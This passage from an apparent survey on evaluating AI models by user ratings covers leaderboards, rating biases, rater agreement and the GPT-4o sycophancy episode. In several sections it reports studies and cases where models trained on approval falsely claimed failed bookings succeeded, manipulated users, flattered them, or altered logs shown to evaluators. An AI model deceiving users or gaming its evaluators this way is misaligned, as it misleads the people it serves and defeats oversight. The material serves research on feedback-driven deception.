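Arena's first leaderboard for agents, which are assistants that carry out tasks with software tools, used five signals (Arena, 2026). Three depend on the user's opinion: clicks on approve or disapprove, praise or complaint in messages, and whether the user accepts a correction. The other two are technical, such as whether the agent tries to use a tool that doesn't exist. Arena assigns models to sessions at random, so that differences in outcome are not due to different people choosing different models.

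A sensible signal can still reward the wrong thing. Arena's measure of corrections originally counted how often a model fixed a mistake after the user pointed it out. This gave models that made more mistakes more chances to pass, and gave no credit to a model that got everything right the first time. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) dates the fix to September 2026, nearly four months after the launch.

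### Biases that users share

One objection to replacing ratings with comparisons is that a vote for A over B is still a self-report. Comparing answers removes the effect of a user's general strictness, but not the effect of their liking for a feature that only one answer has.

Length is the best-known case. *RSI Arena* (2026), whose ratings follow Arena's method, reports that people prefer longer and more heavily formatted answers. If assistants A and B are equally useful, but A's longer answers add 0.58 to its score on the Bradley–Terry scale for every voter, A will win 64% of the votes, however many people vote.

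Arena's remedy is to estimate the effect of style along with the scores:

*P(A beats B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(a − b + s × d))*

Here *d* is how much longer A's answer is and *s* is the effect of length, which Arena estimates from the votes. Arena includes similar terms for formatting. In the example, *s × d* accounts for the whole 0.58, and *a* and *b* are equal. This adjustment has been the default on Arena's leaderboard since May 2025. In May 2026 Arena added corrections for two more biases it had found in votes from ordinary chat sessions, one towards the answer on the left and one towards models from the company whose model had answered earlier.

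Such corrections work only for features that somebody has thought to measure, and they can go too far. A correction for length, for example, may penalise an answer that is longer because it includes a step the user needed. Accuracy is harder to correct for, because voters often can't tell which answer is more accurate. In July 2026, Arena launched a leaderboard that accounts for factual accuracy as well as preference (Arena, 2026), which would be unnecessary if voters reliably chose the more accurate answer.

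Behavioural measures have the same weakness, even though they are not self-reports. A traveller who believes an invented train time will copy it, close the chat and leave for the station, just as they would if the time were correct. The log therefore looks like a success until the train fails to appear.

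## The view that user approval is the wrong target

The most sceptical critics reject user approval as a target altogether, because users can sincerely approve of a wrong answer. A traveller who believes an invented train time would give the assistant a thumbs-up and prefer it to a rival that admitted it couldn't find the timetable. A better questionnaire or more raters would only record the same mistaken belief more precisely.

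### What users can see

During a session, users can see how quickly the assistant responds, judge its tone and clarity, and check some answers, for instance by running a program. But people often ask about subjects they don't know, so they can easily miss factual errors. They may not see the steps an assistant takes with its tools, and most consequences appear after they have given their rating. Even users who see everything may like an answer for reasons that work against them, as when someone in a quarrel enjoys reading that they are entirely right.

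Suppose 100 people ask an assistant to book a flight and the booking tool fails for 20 of them. An honest assistant reports the failures and gets 80 thumbs up, while a dishonest one tells everyone the booking went through and gets 100. These ratings contain no random error, and each reflects exactly how pleased the user was. The dishonest assistant still scores higher, although the same 80 people have tickets and the other 20 don't know they need to try again.

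Training on such scores favours lying. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in several settings, including a booking service whose tool returned errors that users couldn't see. Other language models played the users and gave the ratings, and they tended to give a thumbs-down when the assistant mentioned the error. Within a few rounds of training, the assistant was falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, carrying on as if it had never tried to book, or talking users out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

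In another setting, simulated users wanted encouragement for things such as taking drugs or stealing. Even when only 2% of users rewarded that encouragement, the model learned to recognise those users from background details and encouraged them while giving everyone else proper advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no more problems than before training.

Williams and colleagues wrote the harmful preferences into their simulated users, so the experiment shows the effect of training on such feedback, not how often people give it. They think such feedback is realistic for at least a minority of users. The booking result depends less on this assumption, because users can't lower their ratings for a failure they can't see.

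Making users more suspicious doesn't solve the problem either. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) analyses an agent that works in a computer terminal while a human evaluator sees only a log file, so the agent can win approval by changing what the log shows instead of improving the result. A trusting evaluator can overestimate an agent that hides its errors. A sceptical one can lead the agent to prove itself, for instance by filling the log with detail the evaluator would rather not read.

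Asking users to rate an answer later lets them take into account consequences they have since discovered. *RLHS* (2025) compares models trained on immediate feedback with models trained on feedback given after a simulation of what happened next. Training on immediate feedback produced higher satisfaction at the time, while training on hindsight feedback produced more actual benefit and less regret. This is stronger evidence against instant ratings than against users' opinions in general. However, users who never discover an error will still approve of the answer in hindsight.

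### When more use means less benefit

People can also have all the facts and still do something they would rather not. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare online platforms to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips and refills it. The guest may have loved the chips, or may have been hoping the host would take them away.

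Their mathematical model treats a user as two selves. The impulsive self reacts only to the item just consumed, such as a post or video, and moves straight to the next one if that item appealed to it. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to stay. The reflective self also decides whether to visit the platform at all, by correctly estimating what the whole visit will be worth after accounting for time lost to impulse. The platform aims to benefit its users but can observe only how long they stay.

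The model has four quantities:

- *v* is the average value of an item to the reflective self while it is still interested.
- *W* is the value of what the user could be doing elsewhere.
- *q* is the chance, after each item, that the reflective self is still interested.
- *p* is the chance that an item hooks the impulsive self, which Kleinberg and colleagues call "moreishness".

The average visit then has

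*length = 1 ÷ (1 − q) + p ÷ (1 − p)*

*net benefit = (v − W) ÷ (1 − q) − p × W ÷ (1 − p)*

The first term in each line covers the part of the visit that the reflective self wants. The second term covers the part that continues on impulse, when the user loses *W* on each item and gains nothing from it.

If *v* = 3, *W* = 1 and *q* = 0.5, the reflective self wants two items on average and gains 3 − 1 = 2 from each. The platform then makes its content more moreish but no more valuable.

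| Moreishness (*p*) | Items per visit | Net benefit per visit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 (the user stays away) | 0 |

Visits get longer as *p* rises to 0.8, and beyond that point the user quits. A platform that maximised visit length would therefore settle at 0.8, where the user gains nothing.

Longer visits can also mean that users benefit more. If the platform left *p* at 0 and made its content interesting for longer, raising *q* to 0.8, the average visit would again have five items, but the benefit would be 10 instead of 1. A platform that measures only the length of visits can't tell the two cases apart. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that content can hold people longer without being more moreish, because it is slower to give them what they came for, like a series of instructional videos where one short video would do.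 An assistant that spreads a simple answer over six replies would have the same effect.

The model is therefore a stronger argument against judging assistants by users' behaviour than against asking users. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest, among other remedies, surveying users after each session. If reported benefit rises with session length and then falls, the platform probably has content that is both valuable and hard to stop consuming. A platform can also count its visitors, not only measure how long they stay, because the reflective self stays away when a platform wastes too much of its time.

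Both checks rely on users knowing what a visit is worth to them. That is a reasonable assumption for someone who regrets an evening spent watching videos, but not for someone who believes a false diagnosis or unearned praise. Such a person may report a large benefit and come back the next day.

### The GPT-4o update

These worries have a real example in the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025, when 500 million people were using the product each week. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback to the reward signals, which are the scores that training pushes a model to raise. It had also changed the model's memory and used more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI also says that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and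 probably amplified the shift.

Before the launch, OpenAI ran an A/B test, comparing users of the new version with users of the old one. In these tests OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, and the overall results were favourable. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, and four of them said that users preferred the new version's responses and were more likely to return to it daily. Ratings, comparisons and behaviour thus all favoured the new version.

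The doubts came from staff who tried the model themselves. Some expert testers told the company that it "felt" slightly off, though they did not name sycophancy. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone identified the problem as sycophancy and objected that the model was too eager to validate users and keep conversations going. With no test for sycophancy in its release process and good results on its other evaluations, OpenAI sided with the users.

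OpenAI released the update to everyone on 24 and 25 April. Besides flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. When one user jokingly proposed a café for soggy cereal, it replied that the idea had potential. By Sunday, 27 April, OpenAI had decided the behaviour was unacceptable, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, that version was sycophantic too, but OpenAI did not go back further because it wanted to keep the version's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

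The case is strong evidence that several measures of approval can agree and still mislead a company. It is weaker evidence about thumbs feedback in particular, because OpenAI changed several things at once and published no figures from the A/B test. Employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company had given too much weight in training to exchanges that users liked, which fits OpenAI's own account. The average verdict of the people in the test was misleading, but other user feedback helped to expose the problem. Users began complaining at once, and OpenAI was watching their feedback when it decided to withdraw the update.

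OpenAI also had a standard other than approval for judging the model. As Fortune pointed out, the company had already instructed its models in its published rules to help users, "not flatter them or agree with them all the time".

### What OpenAI changed

In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. OpenAI would still be relying on users' judgment, only later. In its second post, it went further, saying it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, take hands-on testing more seriously, and block a launch over behaviour problems even if the A/B results were good. It also planned to let some users volunteer to try models early.

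OpenAI scored GPT-5's responses for sycophancy and used the scores in training, so a flattering answer could be penalized even if users would have liked it. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the average sycophancy score on a fixed set of test conversations fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model. In early A/B tests, sycophantic responses were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users. These figures rest on outside judgements of the conversations, not on users' own ratings. By the release of GPT-5.1, OpenAI was using A/B tests to estimate how often its models gave undesirable responses in sensitive situations, as well as to measure what users liked.

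OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the August 2026 safety report on ChatGPT's new default models, covers emotional reliance, mental health and factual errors. It has no section on sycophancy, so it is hard to tell whether the earlier improvement has lasted. In one accuracy test, which used past conversations that users had flagged for factual errors, the larger new model made roughly 60% fewer errors than its predecessor. This is a sensible use of user feedback, because people who report an error have usually noticed a problem, while people may give a thumbs-up only because they didn't notice one.

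AI companies still have commercial reasons to pursue user approval. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) plays down time spent as a measure of success, but treats daily, weekly or monthly return as a sign that the product is useful. Two months later, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

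### The charge of paternalism

Some users found GPT-5 colder than GPT-4o and felt that they had lost a friend. GPT-5 was clearly better on OpenAI's sycophancy measure. But if these users understood what they were getting and preferred the warmer assistant, it isn't obvious what entitles a company to call their preference a mistake. OpenAI staff had argued about this years earlier, when customers of the companion app Replika were falling in love with chatbots built on the company's technology. Some staff thought the risks were too great, while others thought adults should be free to do what they wanted. After the complaints about GPT-5, OpenAI let customers choose a personality for ChatGPT, including a "friendly" one.

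Outcome measures still require a value judgement, because somebody has to choose the outcome. Exam marks are a poor test of a tutoring assistant for a retired person learning Italian for fun. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that work with more than 170 mental health experts had cut responses that fell short of its "desired behavior" by 65–80%, but the company and its advisers had defined what was desirable. OpenAI also decided that ChatGPT should help people think through questions such as whether to leave a boyfriend rather than answer them. A user who wants a blunt opinion could reasonably disagree. Kleinberg and colleagues make a similar choice when they count the reflective self's preferences as the person's "actual" ones. Another theorist might say the reflective self is too strict and the late evening was worth it.

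For matters of taste, the quality of a response may depend entirely on the user's opinion. No outside test can show that a joke was funny to someone who didn't laugh. Even sycophancy may sometimes do good. LaMontagne's *AI Sycophancy* describes a research group at MIT that is studying when it does and how changing its level affects users.

Comfort is harder to classify than humour. The developer Simon Willison quotes a 2026 analysis in which Anthropic used an automatic classifier to detect sycophancy in conversations where people asked Claude for personal guidance. It found sycophancy in 9% of these conversations overall, but in 38% of those about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships. One of the classifier's criteria was whether praise matched the merit of the user's ideas, and people have no agreed way to grade spiritual ideas. In a conversation about a relationship, bad advice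 may harm the user's partner, who cannot rate it.

The case for overriding approval is strongest when the harm is severe. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, though this doesn't mean that ChatGPT caused those signs. If all of these users lowered their rating from five stars to one, the overall average would fall by less than 0.003 stars, so a company that wants to protect them has to look for them directly.

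An assistant can often correct a user's information without overruling their preferences. A user who gave a thumbs-up will withdraw it unprompted on learning that the timetable was wrong or the booking failed. Paternalism becomes a serious objection when people have the facts and still prefer the flattering assistant, because critics of user approval then have to argue that those people are wrong about what is good for them.

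## Whether users agree with one another and with outside judges

Two people can have equally good sessions with an assistant and rate it differently. The same answer may have helped one of them more because their needs differed, or they may be equally satisfied but use the scale differently. Differences in needs are useful to know about, but differences in scale use only make assistants harder to compare.

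### Response styles

A response style is a person's habit of using a scale in a certain way, whatever the question. Some people are lenient or strict in every score they give. Some avoid the ends of the scale, so the highest score they give is a 4 out of 5, while others use little except the ends. Some people also tend to agree with any statement.

Habits in answering rating scales differ between countries. In *What if fully agree doesn't mean the same thing across cultures?*, Harzing (2017) summarises her survey of 26 countries. Respondents in Japan were the least inclined to agree, the most inclined to disagree and the most likely to choose the middle of the scale. Southern Europeans and most Latin Americans agreed more readily than northern and western Europeans.

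Such patterns could also reflect real differences of opinion. To rule that out, Mõttus, Allik and colleagues (*The Effect of Response Style on Self-Reported Conscientiousness Across 20 Countries*, 2012) had 2,965 university students rate the same 30 invented people, each described in a few lines, on a five-point scale. The share of non-neutral answers at the ends of the scale ranged from 49% in Hong Kong to 72% in Changchun, in north-eastern China, with Germany at 58% and the United States at 67%. Differences between the 22 samples explained only about 8% of the variation in how often people chose the ends, so a person's country is a poor guide to how they will use a scale.

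Response style can still distort country averages. When most answers are in the upper half of the scale, as they often are for a popular product, people who favour the ends push the average up. The students had also rated their own conscientiousness. Correcting those ratings for response style hardly changed the order of individuals (a correlation of 0.98 with the uncorrected scores), but it changed the order of the samples much more (0.68), and Hong Kong rose 11 places. Other differences between individuals are much larger than the effect of response style, but they largely average out within a sample, whereas a shared response style does not. A lower average rating in Japan than in Brazil is therefore weak evidence that an assistant works worse in Japanese.

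### When strict users get the better assistant

Suppose five lenient and five strict users each try one of two assistants, A or B. All ten would rate A one star higher than B, but four of the strict users happen to get A.

| Users | Would give A | Would give B | Number who got A | Number who got B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 5 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Strict | 3 | 2 | 4 | 1 |

A's average is (5 + 4 × 3) ÷ 5, or 3.4, and B's is (4 × 4 + 2) ÷ 5, or 3.6. B has the higher average even though nobody would have rated it higher than A.

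If a researcher splits these ten users at random, A gets at least four of the strict ones about 10% of the time. With 200 users, half of them strict, a reversal is practically impossible, because more than three-quarters of A's users would have to be strict. But most people aren't randomly assigned an assistant. If demanding professionals pay for A while casual users get B free, the wrong order can persist no matter how many users rate them.

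### How far raters differ

Kulikov and Miller (2018), in *Importance of Search and Evaluation Strategies in Neural Dialogue Modeling*, found that people differed in how highly they rated their own conversations. They paid 41 workers to chat with either another person or one of three versions of a bot, and to score each conversation from 1 to 4. Even among workers who had used the same version, some gave clearly different average scores from others. Nobody had more than six conversations with any version, so part of the gap may be due to chance. A larger follow-up with 332 workers and 1,516 conversations, *Multi-Turn Beam Search for Neural Dialogue Modeling* (2019), also treats raw scores as unfit for comparing systems because some workers score more generously than others.

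People's ratings can differ because of their circumstances as well as their strictness. Prakash, Almansoori and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse*, surveyed 114 people whose partners had used technology to monitor, harass or control them. Each read five answers that assistants had given to other people's questions, and rated how confident they would be in following the advice and how difficult it would be. The intraclass correlation was below 0.4 for both ratings. Some of the disagreement came from differences in participants' situations. For example, one thought it would be hard to get a separate phone plan because their spouse paid the bills, an obstacle that someone who paid their own bills would not face.

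Average ratings still showed a statistically significant difference between Aimee and Ruth, two chatbots built for abuse survivors. On a scale from 0 to 3, confidence averaged 2.35 for Aimee and 1.98 for Ruth, with about 140 ratings for each of the four assistants. However, participants' ratings did not correspond to experts' judgments of the same answers.

Some researchers blame the Likert format for disagreement among raters. In *Towards Best Experiment Design for Evaluating Dialogue System Output*, Santhanam and Shaikh (2019) gave four groups of 40 outside judges the same 50 short conversations, each with several possible replies. One group rated each reply on a Likert scale from 1 to 6, two groups gave each reply a number relative to a reference reply, and one group ranked the replies. The researchers concluded that the Likert ratings were the least reliable.

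Their figures support only part of that conclusion. They calculated intraclass correlations for agreement, which falls if one judge always scores a point below another, and for consistency, which is unaffected by such a constant gap. Likert ratings had the lowest agreement on both readability (0.59) and coherence (0.77). Their consistency was tied for lowest on readability (0.75) but second highest on coherence (0.83). Much of their disadvantage therefore came from some judges being stricter than others, which a researcher can correct for.

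The result also did not replicate. In *A reproduction study of methods for evaluating dialogue system output*, Braggaar, Tomas and colleagues (2022) reran the four surveys with new judges. Likert ratings scored between 0.87 and 0.94, and on each of the four figures they were either the highest or within 0.01 of the highest.

All of these values seem to describe the average of a whole group, which would explain why they look high. In the original study, the consistency of Likert readability ratings was 0.75 for all 40 judges, 0.61 for the 25 quicker ones and 0.58 for the 15 slower ones. The reliability of an average falls by roughly this much when it includes fewer judges. By the Spearman–Brown formula, a reliability of 0.75 for 40 judges implies only about 0.07 for one.

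### Correcting for the rater

The simplest way to correct for differences in strictness is to have each person rate several assistants in random order. In the example of the ten users, everyone would then give A one star more than B, so the average difference would be one star however strict they were. Asking people to rank the assistants has a similar effect, and Harzing reports that ranking completely removed the differences in response style between countries. Both methods are harder to use because many people use only one assistant.

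Another fix is to standardise each person's scores, as Ji and colleagues did, but this fails when people have rated only one assistant. A user who has only used A, and loves it, may rate it 5 every time. Subtracting that user's average turns every rating into 0, which removes their real approval of A along with any tendency to rate leniently. Mõttus and colleagues similarly warn that a person's average can contain real information as well as bias.

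Kulikov and Miller instead estimated each person's leniency together with the quality of the bots:

*score = quality of the bot + leniency of the rater + random error*

Their model starts from the assumption that a rater's leniency is probably near zero, and moves away from it as evidence builds up. If the quality of the bots were already known, a rater whose *n* scores were on average *d* points higher than expected would get an estimated leniency of

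*d × n ÷ (n + 1)*

If a rater scores one conversation a point too high, the model estimates their leniency at 0.5 points, and after six such conversations the estimate is 0.86. The model then adjusts for that leniency when it estimates the bots' quality.

The three versions of the bot used the same trained model and differed only in how they searched for a reply. Greedy search picks the most likely next word each time, beam search builds several candidate sentences at once, and iterative beam search repeats beam search to find more varied candidates.

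| Conversation partner | Raw average | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| Bot with greedy search | 2.56 | 2.30 |
| Bot with beam search | 2.67 | 2.70 |
| Bot with iterative beam search | 2.80 | 2.67 |
| Another person | 3.62 | 3.37 |

The correction widened the gap between greedy and beam search from 0.11 to 0.40 and reversed the order of the two beam methods. But each corrected score has an uncertainty of about 0.25, so it is unclear which beam method people liked more, and even the gap of 0.40 is not decisive. The method also needs people who have rated more than one conversation, because a single low rating could come from a strict user or a bad session.

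Ordinal models don't assume that the steps of a scale are equal. If one assistant gets two 4s and another gets a 3 and a 5, their averages are equal, but going from 4 to 5 may take a bigger improvement than going from 3 to 4. An ordinal model assumes that satisfaction varies continuously and that thresholds divide it into the available answers. Suppose that satisfaction runs from 0 to 10 and a typical user's thresholds are 2, 4, 6 and 8. A satisfaction of 7 lies between the third and fourth thresholds, so this user answers 4. A user who favours the ends of the scale might have thresholds of 4, 4.5, 5.5 and 6, and would answer 5 at the same level of satisfaction. Extended versions of the model estimate how the thresholds differ between people or countries.

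Differences in how people use a rating scale can change a study's conclusion. Ulitzsch, Henninger and Meiser (2024), in *Differences in response-scale usage are ubiquitous in cross-country comparisons*, reanalysed a survey in which people in 45 countries described their experiences of love. The original researchers had reported that these experiences were more intense in more developed countries, up to a point, and less intense beyond it. When the model accounted for differences between countries in the use of the ends of the scale, the standardised size of this curve fell by half and was no longer distinguishable from zero. Ulitzsch and colleagues recommend trying more than one such adjustment, because several exist and it is hard to tell which is best for a given dataset.

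A single star rating contains too little information to estimate one user's thresholds. Researchers can instead measure response style by asking people to rate descriptions of invented people. Mõttus and colleagues think that five or fewer descriptions may be enough, and that only some respondents need to rate them. An AI company could similarly ask a few hundred users in each country to score the same handful of sample conversations, then use the results to adjust other users' ratings of their own conversations.

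### Whether an outsider can supply the rating

Most users never rate their conversations, so researchers often ask somebody else to read the transcript and score it. Alexa Prize users' rankings of 15 bots had a correlation of 0.93 with Amazon employees' rankings, but those employees had chatted with the bots themselves, so the correlation doesn't measure how well users agree with people who only read the transcripts.

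Evidence about readers is less encouraging. In *Towards Unified Dialogue System Evaluation*, Finch and Choi (2020) had an expert rate Alexa Prize conversations that users had already rated, and described the agreement as "dramatically low". The expert gave 1 or 2 stars to 56% of the conversations, and users to 40%. The expert's strictness alone can't explain the low agreement. If the expert had given low ratings to every conversation that users rated low, plus another 16% of all conversations, the two would have agreed on 84% of conversations, for a kappa of about 0.69.

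The later study *Exploring the Impact of Human Evaluator Group on Chat-Oriented Dialogue Evaluation* (Finch, Finch and Choi, 2024) used 400 conversations between 46 students and four bots. The students rated their own conversations on eight qualities, and three groups of outsiders rated many of the same transcripts. The table shows agreement on overall quality, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

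| Outside judges | Agreement with the students who chatted | Agreement with each other |
|---|---|---|
| 3 chatbot developers | 0.34 | 0.61 |
| 8 other students | 0.28 | 0.46 |
| 32 crowdworkers | 0.23 | 0.29 |

The crowdworkers agreed with one another barely more than with the users, so their mismatch with users may be mostly noise. Averaging the ratings of several crowdworkers would reduce that noise. The developers shared a view that differed from the users', so adding more developers would not bring the average closer to what users felt. The three annotators in Ferreira and colleagues' study of recipes and repairs showed the same pattern.

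How well outsiders agree also depends on what they have to judge. Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues (2026), in *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?*, asked crowdworkers to read 200 conversations in which one person recommended films to another, and to answer 18 items from the point of view of the person seeking a film. They calculated the reliability of a single rating as

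*variation between conversations ÷ (variation between conversations + variation between raters + random error)*

Agreement between individual raters was 0.30 for satisfaction and 0.12 for how human the recommender seemed. Averaging about five raters raised the figures to 0.69 and 0.41.

A simpler model without a term for each rater gave an intraclass correlation of exactly zero for 17 of the 18 items. Müller and colleagues attribute the zeros to differences in how strictly raters scored. That explanation is doubtful, because such differences should have lowered the estimates from both models. The zeros may instead come from a fault in fitting the simpler model. A separate measure based on the order of the ratings was 0.28 for satisfaction, which supports the higher estimate.

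The study had no ratings from the film seekers, so it can't show whether the crowdworkers guessed the seekers' satisfaction correctly. The crowdworkers also didn't distinguish well between the 18 items. They gave similar scores for satisfaction, trust and intention to use the system again, as if they were rating all three from one general impression.

Outside judges have particular trouble judging for someone whose tastes differ from their own. In *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), pairs of human judges agreed 94% of the time about ordinary prompts and 40% of the time about prompts tailored to a particular user, though the sample was small. *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026) asked annotators which of two systems a user would find more satisfying, and agreement among the annotators was low (kappa = 0.19).

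Outside judges can agree closely with one another. In *GAUGE* (2026), three people independently rated satisfaction in 150 transcripts, with an alpha of 0.79. But language models played the users in these conversations, so the judges' ratings could not be checked against real users' opinions.

### Language models as outside judges

Language models can read far more transcripts than people can. *GAUGE* found that two models matched human judges' ratings (correlations of 0.83 and 0.85) about as closely as the judges matched one another (0.85). But outside judges' ratings are easier to match than the user's own.

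*When Robots Rate Their Own Interactions* (Lockwood, Mahmud and colleagues, 2026) compares language models' ratings of conversations with users' own. It uses an existing dataset in which 25 older adults each talked with a robot in Swedish for about seven minutes and rated the experience from 1 to 5. Five language models took the robot's role and used translated transcripts to rate how each person had found the conversation. Correlations between the models' ratings and the users' ranged from 0.46 to 0.72 for enjoyment and from 0.18 to 0.65 for satisfaction.

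The models overestimated satisfaction. People's ratings averaged 3.29, while the models' averages ranged from 3.56 to 4.06. The models' ratings also varied less, with standard deviations of 0.40 to 0.77, compared with 1.12 for people. Some narrowing is expected, because good predictions vary less than the thing they predict. With a correlation of 0.65, the ideal standard deviation would be 0.65 × 1.12, or about 0.73. The overestimation is the more serious problem, because a company relying on these models would think its users were more satisfied than they were.

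The models did worst on comfort, which the researchers measured by reversing the answers to an item about whether talking to the robot felt strange. All five models' ratings correlated negatively with people's own, from −0.44 to −0.67, so the models tended to give higher comfort ratings to people who had felt less comfortable. Lockwood and colleagues think the models mistook engagement for comfort. An error in reversing one set of answers would produce the same pattern, so the finding needs checking. Each model gave nearly the same ratings when asked again, but this repeatability is little evidence of validity.

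*AttuneBench* (Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues, 2026) used 200 conversations, many on personal subjects, in which 11 participants rated on a four-point scale how well the assistant had suited them. Of the eleven models tested, the best predicted the exact rating 46.5% of the time and the worst 24.5%, compared with 25% for random guessing. Even the best result is modest, because always choosing the most common rating might also do better than random guessing.

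### Agreeing on the ranking but not on the conversation

Outsiders who misjudge single conversations can still rank assistants much as users do. Take the earlier illustration based on the Alexa ratings, in which only 4% of the variation in single ratings came from the bots. Suppose that users and outsiders respond to the same differences between bots and that everything else in their ratings is unrelated. Their scores for the same conversation then correlate at only 0.04. If each group's ratings are averaged over 300 conversations per bot, the correlation between the two sets of averages is

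0.04 ÷ (0.04 + 0.96 ÷ 300) ≈ 0.93

Almost total disagreement about single conversations is thus compatible with a correlation as high as the one in the Alexa Prize.

Finch and colleagues compared ratings from users and outside judges. They measured the gap between each pair of bots in standard deviations and checked how much it changed from one group of judges to another. Among groups other than the developers, the gap in Likert ratings rarely changed by more than 0.2, which they consider minor. But the students who had chatted with the bots saw an average gap in overall quality of only 0.36, so a change of 0.2 could be more than half of it and could easily reverse the order of two similar bots. The groups differed more when they chose between two conversations than when they scored each one, which counts against the idea that comparisons are always more dependable.

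The developers showed the opposite pattern to the Alexa example. They agreed with other groups about single conversations at least as well as anyone did, but differed most about how far apart the bots were, probably because they gave more extreme scores. Their ratings put the bots an average of 0.43 standard deviations apart on overall quality and 1.10 apart on grammar, compared with 0.58 on grammar for the students who had chatted. A team that relied on its own developers might therefore spend too much time correcting grammatical mistakes that its users notice less.

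## How reference points, scale format and wording move a score

The same person may score the same session differently depending on what they compare it with, how the scale looks and what the question asks about. An evaluator can therefore raise or lower a score without changing the assistant. Users' standards can also change between surveys, even when the form stays the same.

### A reference answer worth 100

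An anchor is a number or example that people see before rating and that pulls their rating towards it. *Studying the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Evaluation of Conversational Agents* (Santhanam, Karduni and Shaikh, 2020) tested how anchors affect ratings of chatbot replies. As outside judges, 77 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers each read 50 Reddit conversations with replies from three small language models. They rated the replies for readability (whether the text was fluent and easy to understand) and coherence (whether it fitted the topic and context).

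The workers used magnitude estimation, which lets people use any number to express how strong a quality is. A reply that seems twice as readable as another should get twice the number. The experiment had a two-by-two design with four groups of 18 to 22 people. Two groups saw a reference reply with a value of 100 for both qualities, and the other two saw none. Within each pair, one group answered both questions on one screen and the other on separate screens.

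| Layout | Measure | No anchor | Anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | Mean rating | 58.92 | 72.94 |
| | ICC, readability | 0.74 | 0.921 |
| | ICC, coherence | 0.76 | 0.855 |
| Separate screens | Mean rating | 61.25 | 69.02 |
| | ICC, readability | 0.874 | 0.835 |
| | ICC, coherence | 0.151 | 0.727 |

The anchor moved the average about a third of the way to 100 when both questions were on one screen, and about a fifth of the way when they were on separate screens. Consistency between raters, measured by the intraclass correlation (ICC), rose in three of the four comparisons and fell slightly in the other.

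The anchor's effect on average ratings came almost entirely from workers who took longer than average. It raised the faster workers' ratings by only about two points in either layout, compared with 33 points on one screen and 24 on separate screens for the slower workers. Only eleven of the slower workers had no anchor, so a few people who chose low numbers could explain much of the result.

The higher ratings may not be mistakes. A worker with no reference has to make up a unit, so 60 may mean "good" to one person and "mediocre" to another. The reference gives workers a common unit, so 73 means roughly "three-quarters as good as the reference reply". Some of the extra consistency may come from sharing that unit.

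Agreement that comes from an anchor is not evidence of validity, because the anchor gives every rater the same cue, whether or not that cue relates to quality. Suppose someone asks for a film to watch with a five-year-old, and the reference reply suggests a cartoon about a dog. One assistant suggests a frightening cartoon about a dog, and another suggests a gentle film about a bear. If the raters all judge by resemblance to the reference, they will agree closely in favor of the frightening cartoon, even though it is the worse suggestion for a five-year-old.

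Santhanam and Shaikh suspect that anchoring affected ratings in their comparison of four rating methods. Readability and coherence should be fairly separate, since a fluent reply can be off topic. The correlation between them was only 0.1 on the Likert scale, but 0.79 among workers who saw a reference worth 100 and 0.77 among workers whose reference value varied between conversations. Magnitude estimation could also have contributed to the higher correlations, because a worker who likes large numbers will use them for both qualities.

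Santhanam and colleagues describe the anchoring experiment as exploratory. It was small, and the anchored groups always saw the number and the reference text together, so the results can't show which one affected the ratings. The raters also weren't users rating their own sessions. Such users don't usually see a reference answer, but they may well remember how another assistant handled a similar request.

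### The assistants a user already knows

Researchers have measured how much a synthetic speech recording's score depends on the other recordings in the test. The listeners are outside judges, who rate recordings from 1 ("very bad") to 5 ("very good"). *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech* (Cooper and Yamagishi, 2023) began with 187 sources of speech, mostly synthesis systems from more than a decade of research, which listeners had already rated in one large test. New listeners then rated recordings from only the best half, quarter, eighth or sixteenth of those sources.

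One system's average fell by 1.28 points when listeners heard it only among the eleven best. In the original test, none of those eleven had received a single rating of 1, but in the new test many ratings were 1s. Listeners tend to spread their ratings over the whole scale, whatever the quality of the recordings. In the extreme case, a person would give 1 to the worst thing they had experienced, 5 to the best, and place everything else in proportion:

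*score = 1 + 4 × (quality − worst) ÷ (best − worst)*

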